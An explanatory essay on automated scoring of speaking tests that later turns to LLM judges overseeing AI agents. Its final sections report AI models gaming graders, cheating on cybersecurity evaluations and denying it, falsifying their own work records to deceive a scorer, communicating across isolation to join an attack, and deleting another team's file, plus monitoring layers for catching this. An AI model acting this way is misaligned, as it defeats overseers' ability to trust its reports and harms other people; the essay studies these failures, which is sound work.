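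Raters' judgments can also shift with the situation. In *Testing the malleability of teachers' judgments of second language speech*, researchers tried to bias teachers against the learners they were about to rate. Native-speaking teachers gave lower ratings for comprehensibility, accent, and vowel and consonant accuracy, while non-native teachers rated the learners favourably on every measure. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, whether untrained raters were native speakers was the background factor that best predicted the scores they gave.

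But human markers are not always biased. Morley and Walland describe British studies in which researchers varied the gender and ethnic origin associated with English and history exam scripts and found no bias in the marking. These were written exams, and there is good reason to test speaking examiners separately, because they always hear the candidate's accent.

### What is known about speech LLMs

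Recent studies have found that a speaker's accent can affect how speech LLMs respond, but these studies mostly measure how well the models serve speakers rather than how fairly they score them.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that models gave to people with different accents. An LLM judge compared the answers in pairs, and answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6% of the time, the lowest rate of any accent. The models were about equally polite to everyone, so the difference was mainly in how helpful they were. But when the judge picked the best and worst answers from 238 groups, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any accent and mainstream American English, so the effect, if it is real, is probably small.

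How much a speaker's accent changes an audio model's answers seems to depend on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured this change in a check with 24 speakers. On the study's scale, it averaged 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed candidates. The lower figure is mildly reassuring because reviewing candidates is closer to scoring, but it doesn't come from an English test.

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, gave nine audio models 11,200 spoken questions in English, Chinese and Korean, balanced by gender and accent. The models were fairly robust to the speaker's gender but much more sensitive to the question's language and the order of the answer options.

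### Same content, different style

A testing organisation can't change a candidate's first language to see whether her score changes, so it has to compare different people and assume they are equally able. A developer who uses an LLM to judge written answers can run a much better test by writing the same answer in two ways and comparing the scores.

Removing names from the answers is a sensible first step. Morley and Walland cite research in which LLMs rated the same CV higher when it carried a name associated with white people or men. But wording can also reveal who someone is. Morley and Walland describe an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, published in 2024, in which five language models chose adjectives to describe the writer of a text. The models saw the same content in either Standard American English or African American English. GPT-4 chose positive adjectives for African Americans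 when the prompt mentioned the writer's race, but negative ones when only the dialect indicated it.

The experiment used old models and had them choose adjectives, which isn't the same as grading. But it shows why a developer shouldn't just ask a judge whether it treats groups equally, or test it with labels such as "this writer is African American", because a model can do well on an explicit test and still respond differently to the dialect itself.

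Suppose a judge scores explanations of photosynthesis from 0 to 10. The developer could take 100 answers and ask fluent speakers of another dialect to rewrite them without changing the science. Other people should check that the rewrites leave nothing out. The judge scores both versions in separate calls, and the developer averages the differences in score. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, 100 pairs are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.2 points.

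Any rewriting might change the score, so the developer also needs a third version, reworded in the original dialect. If rewriting answers in the new dialect lowers scores by 0.5 points on average and ordinary rewording lowers them by 0.1, the dialect probably accounts for about 0.4 points of the drop. The developer should also remove a scientific point from some answers and check that their scores fall, because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would appear fair in the dialect comparison.

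The same method works for comparing plain and elaborate styles, or two languages. A lower score for the Korean version might mean only that the translator left something out, so bilingual readers should compare each pair before the judge scores it.

The developer must also decide in advance which differences should affect a score. Dialect is irrelevant to whether someone understands photosynthesis, but a judge of formal business letters could reasonably take off points for slang. The decision is harder for a speaking test. A strong accent should lower a clarity score only if listeners can't follow it, and listeners differ in which accents they can follow. So the developer would need ratings from listeners with different language backgrounds before deciding that the machine had treated an accent unfairly.

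## What happens when those being judged learn what the scorer rewards?

Testing organisations validate a scoring machine on existing answers, mostly given before anyone had learned to prepare for that machine. Once the machine scores a real test, candidates and their coaches have good reason to find out what it rewards. Candidates can then produce more of that without improving their English, and the scores become less accurate even though the machine hasn't changed.

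### How a good measurement stops working

Suppose five learners have true abilities from 1 to 5, and the better ones naturally speak faster. A machine scores them with this made-up formula:

score = (2 × words per second) − 1

| Learner | Ability | Natural speech rate | Score | Rate after coaching | Score after coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 5 |
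| C | 3 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 3.0 | 5 |

At first, the machine's scores match ability perfectly. Then a coach teaches A and B to talk faster, and the correlation between score and ability falls from 1 to 0.19. The machine still measures speech rate correctly. Speech rate used to reflect ability because people who find words easily talk faster, but A and B now talk faster because they were coached to.

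If the coach had instead taught all five to speak half a word per second faster, everyone would have gained a point. The correlation would still be 1, but a college with a pass mark of 3 would start admitting B.

Real scoring machines use many features, which makes them harder to game. But IELTS notes in its guidance on automated marking that machines easily measure speech rate and long pauses, and have more trouble with argument and implied meaning. So the qualities that are easiest to measure are often ones a candidate can rehearse without learning to say more.

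Candidates also act on false beliefs about the machine. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, describe coaching for PTE Academic, Pearson's English test for university and visa applicants. Some candidates learn to speak unnaturally quickly or imitate a British accent because someone has told them that the machine gives higher scores for it. Pearson says this advice is based on incorrect assumptions. Following it can still hurt candidates, who spend time practising an accent instead of improving their English and may be harder to understand during the test. Hughes and Clesham call all such strategies "gaming" rather than cheating because many candidates who use them don't mean to deceive anyone.

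### Memorised answers

The most common strategy on PTE Academic is to memorise a script before seeing the question. In one speaking task, candidates look at a picture or chart for 25 seconds and then describe it for 40. In another, they hear up to 90 seconds of a lecture and retell it. Some candidates recite general-purpose sentences and add a few details, and some decide before the test which details they will claim to see in the picture.

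Pearson found the same scripts in answers to many different questions. This suggests that candidates were mostly not memorising answers to leaked questions, and that changing the questions more often would not have stopped them from using scripts.

A candidate can also speak more smoothly when she recites a sentence than when she has to make one up. A machine could then measure her fluency accurately and still overestimate how well she speaks in her own words.

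One defence is to check whether the answer is relevant. Since 2009, Pearson's system has given zero to answers that are too short, completely off topic, unintelligible or not in English. But a vague script can seem relevant to almost any question. Hughes and Clesham report that both the software and expert raters find the newer scripts hard to spot.

Relevance checks can also be weakest on new questions, where testers most need them. Knill and colleagues tested a detector that compared the transcript of an answer with the question. With the better of their two speech recognisers, it scored about 0.97 out of 1 on questions from its training data, but only 0.76 when both the question and the off-topic answers were new. Testing organisations add new questions to make memorising harder, so a detector like this would do worst just after they add them.

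Their data contained no real off-topic answers, so the researchers substituted genuine answers to other questions. Those are probably easier to detect than a script someone wrote to fit any question. The study dates from 2018, and current language models may well handle unfamiliar questions better.

### How Pearson detects scripts

In 2022 Pearson added software that looks for the scripts themselves. Pearson first built a collection of known scripts. For essays, software found long passages that recurred across large numbers of answers, and researchers checked them. For speech, people labelled the scripts. Another program now compares each new answer with the collection and gives it a "gaming score" from 0 to 1, based on how closely the answer resembles known scripts, how much original content it has, and how coherent it is. Simply counting matching words would be unfair, because good essays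 share phrases such as "in conclusion".

The software automatically gave zero to any answer whose gaming score passed a set threshold. Pearson therefore had to show that honest candidates would not be penalized, and it had two people independently judge whether 2,000 essays and 1,000 spoken answers showed gaming. The raters agreed with each other on 1,530 of the essays. The software flagged 16 of those that neither rater had, but researchers re-examined the 16 and decided that the software had been right about every one. The raters agreed on 823 of the spoken answers, and the software produced no false positives among them.

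This is good evidence that false accusations are rare, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers who re-examined the 16 essays knew the software had flagged them. The main figures leave out the 470 essays and 177 spoken answers on which the raters disagreed, which are probably the hardest. Even if all 823 spoken answers had been honest, finding no errors would be compatible with a false accusation in about one in 270 honest answers. Hughes and Clesham also don't report how much gaming the software missed, which may be a lot because Pearson had set the threshold to avoid false accusations.

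### What people notice and what they miss

The two raters agreed on 82.3% of the spoken answers and 76.5% of the essays. We can't tell how much better than chance this is without knowing how many answers they flagged. For example, two people who each flagged 10% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Hughes and Clesham suggest that some raters were stricter than others, some made ordinary mistakes, and some had never heard the memorised script before. Software can compare every answer in the test, whereas an examiner who hears a few hundred may never hear the same script twice. People are better placed to judge whether the original part of an answer is an honest attempt at the question. Pearson's raters mark an answer down only if a large part of it is memorised and the rest doesn't adequately address the question.

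In 2024 Pearson announced that it would combine human and automated scoring. A human rater would score the content of both speaking tasks and see a label from the software, such as "Some evidence of gaming". According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, people and software now both score content in seven of the test's 22 question types, and a second person decides when the scores differ. Only the software scores pronunciation and fluency.

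Pearson tried the 2024 arrangement on 998 people, and the speaking scores with and without human markers correlated at 0.95. Hughes and Clesham conclude that candidates who don't rely on memorised answers will see no change. A correlation can't show that, because an overall shift in scores wouldn't affect it. The raters also didn't see the software's labels, so the trial couldn't test whether the labels influence them.

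Pearson plans to keep training the software on the raters' decisions. If raters tend to go along with the software's labels, it will partly be learning from its own output. Pearson could check for this by hiding the label on a random sample of answers.

Hughes and Clesham also want tasks that are harder to prepare a script for. But they expect motivated candidates to learn to game those too, so Pearson keeps searching websites, social media and its own candidates' answers for new scripts.

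### Measuring the risk before launch

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argue that before testers use a scoring machine, they should measure how easily people could game it. They proposed a general method and tried it on open-source software for scoring short written answers. An ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), describes the basic procedure. Testers have the machine score a set of answers, alter every answer as someone gaming the test might, and then have it score the altered versions.

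Suppose altering the answers in a way that adds nothing of value raises their average score from 3.0 to 3.4. The strategy is then worth 0.4 points on that machine. Human raters should score the altered answers too, because if the trick also fools them, the problem is in the task or the rubric, and replacing the machine won't solve it.

The method covers only strategies that someone has thought of, but testers can use what they find to improve the machine. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made graders significantly harder to game, especially when they combined several graders' results. They also found GPT-4 promising at recognising gamed answers. Morley and Walland hope that studying the internal workings of LLM markers will eventually reveal exploitable weaknesses directly.

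### From a few attempts to millions

A candidate might pay to take a test three or four times and get only a handful of scores, whereas an AI model in training can receive millions from the same judge.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 hits a flaw in the judge and gets full marks whatever its quality. A candidate who gives five answers has about a 0.05% chance of hitting the flaw by accident. A model that produces a million answers will hit it about 100 times, and training on those high scores will make the model hit it more often, even without intending to or being told about the flaw.

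A judge's errors also matter more when a developer uses the judge to pick the best of many answers. Suppose the judge's score is an answer's real quality plus a random error, and that quality and error each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's scores then correlate with real quality at about 0.71, just above the usual minimum for a speaking test.

| Answers to choose from | Judge's score for the winner | Winner's real quality | Overestimate |
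|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

These are averages over many selections. The winner scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the judge's error happened to favor it, and that lucky error grows with the number of answers. Choosing from more answers still helps in this example, because the winner's real quality rises too. But the example assumes that the judge's errors are no larger for strange answers than for ordinary ones. If the judge wildly overrates a few strange answers, a long enough search will find those instead of the good ones.

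In 2022, researchers at OpenAI used a large model as a stand-in for human judgment and smaller models as the judges. As they trained a model to score well with a small judge, that judge's scores kept rising, while the stand-in's scores rose at first and then fell. The problem is older than language models. Anthropic gives the example of an AI system that earned rewards for passing checkpoints in a boat-racing game and learned to keep collecting those rewards instead of finishing the race.

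A developer therefore can't rely on a comparison of the judge's scores with human scores from before training, because it covers only the kinds of answers the model gave then. People need to score new answers as training continues. If the judge's scores keep rising and the human scores don't, the model is probably learning to give answers that the judge scores too highly.

### Models that work out what the grader wants

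A capable model may also form beliefs about its grader and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in a model's training. The model had to produce a random odd number, but it answered 4 after a stray note in its input implied that the grader rewarded even ones.

To measure how strongly such beliefs affect behaviour, the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents claimed that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents claimed the reverse. If the first copy then used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the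 leadership would have a negative gap.

They applied this method to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the leadership, the gap stayed small. They also checked the method on a model that another lab had deliberately trained to exploit its graders. As expected, its gap was larger, at 86 points compared with 33 for the original model.

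Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept that promise in the late version than in the early version.

A model like this could do very well on an honesty test only because it expects the grader to reward honesty. Its score would be weak evidence of what it would do when it thought nobody was grading. But o3 is an old model, and these were unfinished versions with planted beliefs, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to current products.

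Learning to fool a grader can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which researchers gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards and then trained it on programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals. Strict instructions against cheating made this worse, perhaps because a model that cheats anyway also learns to disobey.

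### How often AI agents cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, have more ways to get a score they don't deserve. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's tests of what models can do. An agent that gets round a difficult task may appear to have a skill it lacks, and asking it what it did is not much help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

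In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating can inflate results. Twenty-two models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks, and the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% after excluding passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Strict instructions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted towards probing the test's infrastructure.

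Kouremetis reports that an earlier check by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in only 0.3% of its records for the same set of tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different models and conditions. NIST used software to search the records and had people confirm each case. This prevents false accusations, but, as with Pearson's scripts, it can't reveal cases the software missed, and NIST warns that there may be some.

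In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

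With so few scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, was 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models, though, is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, as testing organisations do with their questions. But a model could still recognise that it was being tested for cheating and behave well for that reason, so a low rate is weaker evidence of how it behaves when unmonitored.

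### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

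Because of an unintended fault in the test, many of these agents had impossible tasks. They soon found a way to produce the result the scorer checked for. But they believed the scorer would also examine the record of their work to see whether they had got the result properly, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Some learned to falsify their own records. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. A judge could read such a record accurately and still reach the wrong verdict, because the record itself is partly false.

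The figures are approximate because METR's three investigators had over a thousand very long records to review and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. The investigators also had to infer the agents' motives, though they could read the agents' written reasoning as well as their messages.

Like the candidates who practise a British accent, the agents were preparing for a scorer that didn't exist. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat, and the agents' first method would have passed. Keeping the scoring rules secret would not have prevented this, since the agents were acting on a guess. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented it, because an agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating.

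## When should a machine pass a case to a human?

An examiner can correct a machine's score only if she listens to the answer. If examiners listened to every answer, using the machine would save very little money, so testing organisations have to decide which answers they hear and whose score counts.

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a machine gives the TOEFL candidate who talked about city life a 4, and an examiner would give her a 3.

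In combined scoring, the machine and an examiner both score every answer, and the testing organisation averages the two scores. If the examiner's score counts double, the candidate gets 3.33.

An organisation can instead use the machine only to check the examiner. The examiner's score is final unless the machine's is far from it, in which case a second examiner listens too. A one-point gap is probably too small to need a second examiner, so the candidate gets the first examiner's 3.

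The cheapest design is escalation. The machine scores first, and an examiner takes over only if there is a warning sign, such as a noisy recording. The candidate gets the machine's 4 if her answer raises no warning and the examiner's 3 if it does.

| Design | Answers that people score | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Combined scoring | All | Errors that the person and the machine share |
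| Machine as a check | All | Shared errors, and small errors by the examiner |
| Escalation | Those with a warning sign | Errors that raise no warning |

Combined scoring works because some of the examiner's errors and the machine's cancel out. If the errors are unrelated and the examiner's score has a weight of w:

error variance of the combined score = w² × examiner's error variance + (1 − w)² × machine's error variance

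With error variances of 0.3 for the examiner and 0.6 for the machine, the best weights are two-thirds for the examiner and one-third for the machine. The combined score then has an error variance of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the examiner alone. Using a second, equally good examiner instead of the machine would reduce it to 0.15.

The formula doesn't apply to errors that the human and the machine both make, such as marking down the same accent. *Revisiting reliability with human and machine learning raters* (Xiao, Patz and Wilson, 2026) found that systematic bias in raters caused more of the error in systems combining the two than the machine's random inconsistency did.

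### Adding a machine's score or replacing a person's

It seems natural to give the machine the parts of the job it does best. Davis and Papageorgiou (2021), two ETS researchers, tested this in *Complementary strengths?* with answers from the TOEFL speaking section. Human raters scored each answer separately for delivery (such as fluency and pronunciation), language use (such as vocabulary and grammar) and topic development. SpeechRater, ETS's scoring engine, scored only delivery and language use.

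The researchers then built several combined scores. One used the machine for delivery and people for the rest, another used the machine for language use, and a third used it for both. All three were at least as reliable as the single overall score that human raters normally give. But the most reliable combination used only human scores, and reliability fell steadily as machine scores replaced human ones.

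So the hybrids probably did well because they averaged several scores, not because the machine scored its part better than people did. According to My Speaking Score's *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring* (2022), a test-preparation company's summary of the study, the hybrids had only a very slight advantage over the single human score, and people were at least as reliable as the machine at scoring delivery and language use.

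The all-human scores may look a little better than they were. If the same person gave an answer all three scores, a halo effect could have made the scores more consistent without making them more accurate. Still, dividing the work this way has little benefit, because someone who scores topic development has to listen to the whole answer anyway, and not having to give the other two scores saves her hardly any time.

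### How the TOEFL moved to escalation

Before August 2019, the TOEFL speaking section had six tasks and, by Crandall's count, six ratings, so one person scored each answer. ETS then cut the section to four tasks and added SpeechRater alongside the human raters. This made eight ratings, with the four human ones given more weight.

ETS also used the machine as a check. TOEFL Resources' *Some TOEFL Details*, a post on a test-preparation site, reported that a second person would listen if the human and machine scores were very different. When a candidate asked for a score review, ETS did not use SpeechRater. In 2024, ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* still described both the AI and a person evaluating every response.

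Manna and colleagues write that in the 2026 version, people score only the answers that give the engine trouble and regularly review a random sample. They also write that more than one rater scores each candidate's answers, which is hard to reconcile with an engine that does most of the scoring. Perhaps they mean only the answers that reach people.

The change matters most when the engine is wrong and its confidence is high. Suppose it gives a 4 to an answer that deserves a 2. Under the 2019 rules, a person would have scored the answer too, and the gap between the two scores might have led to a second human rating. Under the new rules, the 4 stands unless the answer is in the random sample. The new test partly makes up for this by having eleven tasks instead of four, so an error on one task affects the total less.

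### Linguaskill's warning signs

Cambridge has published much more about how Linguaskill escalated cases to humans. The details come from Xu and colleagues and describe the test as it was in 2020. Cambridge has since revised the test and more recently described automarkers (its name for scoring machines) as still in development for a new certificated version. It also reported that its hybrid systems for high-stakes tests perform at least as well as examiners.

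In 2020, a test went to an examiner if it met any one of five conditions:

| Condition | What the software measured | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Low grader confidence | How closely the answer resembled the grader's training data | Unusual speech that the grader had not learned to score |
| Low recognition confidence | The speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript | Gibberish or a language other than English |
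| Low audio quality | Noise, distortion, and the difference between loud and quiet parts | A bad recording |
| Very low score | The machine's own score | Weak speakers, with whom the machine was too lenient |
| Very high score | The machine's own score | Strong speakers, with whom it was too harsh |

The last condition covers very good speakers, whose vocabulary can be hard for a machine to judge. In *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human*, Xu explains that the machine judged vocabulary partly by comparing pairs of neighbouring words with those that learners at each level had used. A candidate who makes a joke or invents a metaphor may use word pairs that few other learners do, so the comparison is least useful for the most inventive speakers.

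Cambridge tested the recognition measure on 284 responses, including some with abnormal speech. With a suitable cut-off, it picked out all 19 responses that were not in English. Xu, Jones and colleagues also found that the measure helped to predict how reliable the machine's scores were. But with only 19 non-English responses, a detector that misses one in seven would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. The result also doesn't include how many English speakers the same cut-off would flag.

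A memorised script in clear English could pass all five checks. The recording would be clean, the transcript accurate, and the answer might closely resemble others in the training data. The checks could also miss a bias that the machine had learned from examiners.

### Choosing the cut-offs

Each condition needs a cut-off, such as recognition confidence below 0.9. Cambridge chose all five cut-offs together by having a computer try every combination from a list of possible values. With 20 possible values for each, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations.

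The computer compared the combinations by their recall, the share of the machine's serious errors that the rules catch. A serious error was a result more than one CEFR level away from the examiner's. The machine made such errors on 3.4% of 9,286 tests, or about 316. The cut-offs Cambridge first chose had a recall of 96%, catching about 303 of these errors and missing about 13.

Sending every test to an examiner would give 100% recall, so the search must have had some limit, probably on how many tests could go to examiners. Xu and colleagues don't specify it.

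Precision is the share of flagged tests that contain a serious error. If the rules flag 1,000 tests and 80 of them have serious errors, precision is 8%, and examiners also mark 920 tests that have no serious error. Stricter rules usually catch more errors but also flag more acceptable scores, so precision falls as recall rises. Cambridge chose high recall because it cared more about keeping inaccurate scores from reaching candidates than about saving examiners' time.

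### How much of the result came from people

With escalation to humans, exact agreement with examiners on CEFR levels rose from 56.8% for the machine alone to 95.6%, and the typical error (RMSE) fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Cambridge also reported that 100% of results were within one level, but that figure must be rounded if about 13 serious errors got through.

These figures are impressive, but we can learn little about the machine from them unless we know how many tests went to people. Xu and colleagues say only that it was "a large proportion", but we can work out a minimum.

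The simplest reading is that an escalated test counts as agreement, because its final score is the examiner's own. Agreement rose by 38.8 percentage points (from 56.8% to 95.6%), and each extra match was a test where the examiner's score replaced a wrong level from the machine. So at least 38.8% of tests went to people, and more did if the rules also flagged any tests the machine had got right.

On this reading, the same 95.6% could describe very different machines:

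| Tests that went to people | Machine's agreement on the rest |
|---|---|
| 38.8% | 92.8% |
| 60% | 89.0% |
| 80% | 78.0% |

The other reading is that the 95.6% covers only the scores that stayed with the machine. In that case, the machine matched examiners very well on those tests. But it matched them on only 56.8% of all tests, so at most 59.4% of tests (56.8 ÷ 95.6) stayed with the machine and at least 40.6% went to people. On either reading, examiners marked about two tests in five or more.

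Examiners may have marked many more tests than that. The typical error fell to a quarter of its original size, but the share of tests given the wrong level fell much further, from 43.2% to 4.4%. A fall to a quarter would have left it at 10.8%. We would see this if many of the tests had an error of exactly zero because an examiner's score was being compared with itself. By a rough calculation, the figures fit best if the machine kept only about one test in six and matched the examiner's level on about 73% of those.

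The minimum also limits precision. If at least 38.8% of the 9,286 tests went to people, they marked at least 3,603 tests, of which about 303 had serious errors. So precision was at most 8.4%, or about one test in twelve. Marking the rest still had some use, because many had smaller errors and the examiners' marks provided new training data.

Cambridge chose the cut-offs using the same 9,286 tests it used to report the results, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. A bigger problem is that examiners make errors too. If a second examiner had marked the escalated tests, the two would sometimes have disagreed, and agreement would have been lower than 95.6%.

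### Checking the machine's confidence

A confidence figure is a prediction, and it can be wrong. If a machine reports 90% confidence for 1,000 scores, about 900 should be right. If only 700 are, the machine is overconfident, and a rule that keeps every score with at least 90% confidence will accept the 300 wrong scores.

Texas has published a detailed check of this kind for its state school tests in reading and writing. In spring 2024, an engine scored 9.7 million short answers and essays, and 28.2% of them went to people. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, about 10% of all answers went to people at random, 2% because they were unusual, and 16% because the engine's confidence was low.

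To produce the confidence figures, the developers had the engine score answers that people had already scored. They then trained a second model to predict whether the engine's score would match the human one, based on patterns in the engine's output. Answers with confidence in the lowest tenth went to people.

The confidence figures did identify harder answers. The engine matched the final human score on about 87% of a random sample of short answers, but on only 72.5% of the short answers it flagged for low confidence. Even so, it had matched the human score on most of the answers it flagged.

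The low-confidence rule also missed most of the disagreements. By a rough calculation from the published averages, it caught only about a third of the short answers on which the engine and people disagreed. Many of the others were probably human errors or matters of opinion, which no confidence figure could predict.

The random sample is important because people who see only the flagged answers can learn how often the machine is wrong when its confidence is low, but nothing about the scores it keeps. If examiners re-mark a random 200 of the scores the machine kept and find 20 serious errors, the organisation knows that roughly one kept score in ten is badly wrong. ETS reviews a random sample for the TOEFL, and Cambridge does the same for its writing exams, according to Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing*.

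Texas also passes some spoken answers to humans. According to The Texas Tribune, at least 25% of the speaking and writing assessments in the state's test for English learners went to a human scorer in 2024, up from between 17% and 23% in the previous six years. The share may have risen because the state made its rules for passing on cases stricter, rather than because the machine got worse.

### When a person is no better

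Hard cases are escalated on the assumption that a person will do better than the machine. The Texas figures suggest that people often do only slightly better, because answers that are hard for the engine are hard for people too. Two people scoring the same low-confidence short answers agreed 78.9% of the time, compared with about 85% on the random sample.

The essays were even harder to score. Texas scores each one for ideas and for conventions such as spelling and grammar, using an engine that combines two models. On the low-confidence essays, the two human raters agreed with each other at an average quadratic weighted kappa of only 0.47. The two models agreed with the human raters about as well, at 0.45 and 0.49. A single person's score on one of these essays would therefore be doubtful too.

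Texas deals with this by having two people score every essay that the machine passes on. If their scores for ideas or for conventions differ by more than one point, an expert decides. That costs much more than a single human score, but people's errors may cancel out.

A testing organisation could decide which answers to escalate by comparing the likely benefit with the cost:

benefit of escalation = (machine's chance of error − person's chance of error) × harm done by an error

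Suppose a wrong result does £200 of harm to a candidate and a human score costs £5. If the machine has a 10% chance of being wrong and a person has a 4% chance, using the person reduces the expected harm by £12, so the organisation should pay for the human score. If the chances are 30% and 29%, the reduction is only £2. The machine is much less reliable in the second case, but one more opinion isn't worth the money, though a panel of raters or another question might be.

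Some flagged answers hardly need a human scorer. Texas sent experts the answers in which few of the words appeared in the engine's training data, and the experts gave nearly all of them zero. The agency has considered ending this practice. Human review was more useful for essays that the engine had flagged for an unusual score, such as a high score for a very short essay, because experts gave those a wide range of scores.

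A case can also reach a human through a complaint. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that more than a third of the exams Dallas schools sent for human rescoring came back with higher scores. This is a reason to examine the scoring engine more closely, but it doesn't show that a third of all its scores are too low. Dallas chose which exams to send, presumably ones whose scores looked too low, and human rescoring would also have raised some scores if the first scorer had been a person.

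### When people stop disagreeing

An examiner who can see the machine's score may simply accept it. If the flagging has a precision of 8%, an examiner who accepted the machine's score on every flagged test would be seriously wrong on only about one in twelve. She would work faster than her colleagues, and her agreement with the machine would look excellent. If her managers took that agreement as proof that the machine was accurate, they might cut back on checks.

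Experiments in medicine show how strong this effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Speaking examiners may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to think they are immune.

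People can also stop checking a whole system. In 2026 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, fined Cambridge English £875,000 over errors in the automatic marking of IELTS listening and reading. The software compared candidates' answers with answers experts had set in advance, a much simpler job than scoring speech. Between August 2023 and September 2025, it marked 93,865 responses wrongly across 7.7 million tests. Cambridge found the problem only when it updated its error-monitoring system.

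That is about one wrong response for every 82 tests. If the errors had been spread evenly, people who carefully re-marked 1,000 random tests would have found about a dozen. The case shows how long errors can last in a system that nearly always works. It doesn't prove that anyone deferred to the machine, since the monitoring may have failed for other reasons.

Requiring people to take part in marking doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Principles of AI use in marking* states that using AI as the only means of deciding a student's mark breaks Ofqual's regulations. But an exam board could have a person approve every mark, and her review would add almost nothing if she approved them all.

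The simplest protection is to hide the machine's score. Texas does this, so its human raters have to form their own opinions, and the agency can use their scores as an independent check on the machine. An examiner who is investigating why the machine flagged an answer may need to see its score, but she can score the answer herself first.

An organisation that does show examiners the machine's scores can measure their influence by adapting the seeding method it uses to monitor examiners. It could take 200 answers that senior examiners agree deserve a 2, and show half of the examiners a false machine score of 4. If those examiners give an average of 2.9 and the others give 2.1, the false score has raised their marks by an average of 0.8 points. As with ordinary seeds, only the senior examiners' marks should count.

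## What changes when an LLM judge oversees other AI systems?

A testing organisation that doubts a machine's score can ask an examiner to listen to a minute of speech. A company whose AI agents produce millions of records, some longer than several novels, doesn't have enough people to read them all. LLM judges therefore do most of the reading, and people see only what the judges pass on to them.

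### From an agent's record to a human response

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program run faster. It edits the timer instead of improving the program, so that every run appears to take one second. It leaves a record of its commands, their results and often its written reasoning.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company looks for this kind of behaviour when it uses its models internally. The system has four automated layers. The first consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the numbers inside a model for warning signs as it works. The next three are a model that reviews the record, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond, ideally before an incident gets worse.

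In an example with invented numbers, the reviewer gives the record with the edited timer a suspicion score of 85 out of 100, above the threshold of 70 for a closer look. An agent with more tools then compares the old and new versions of the timer file and reports to a person, who might stop the coding agent, undo the edit and search for similar cases.

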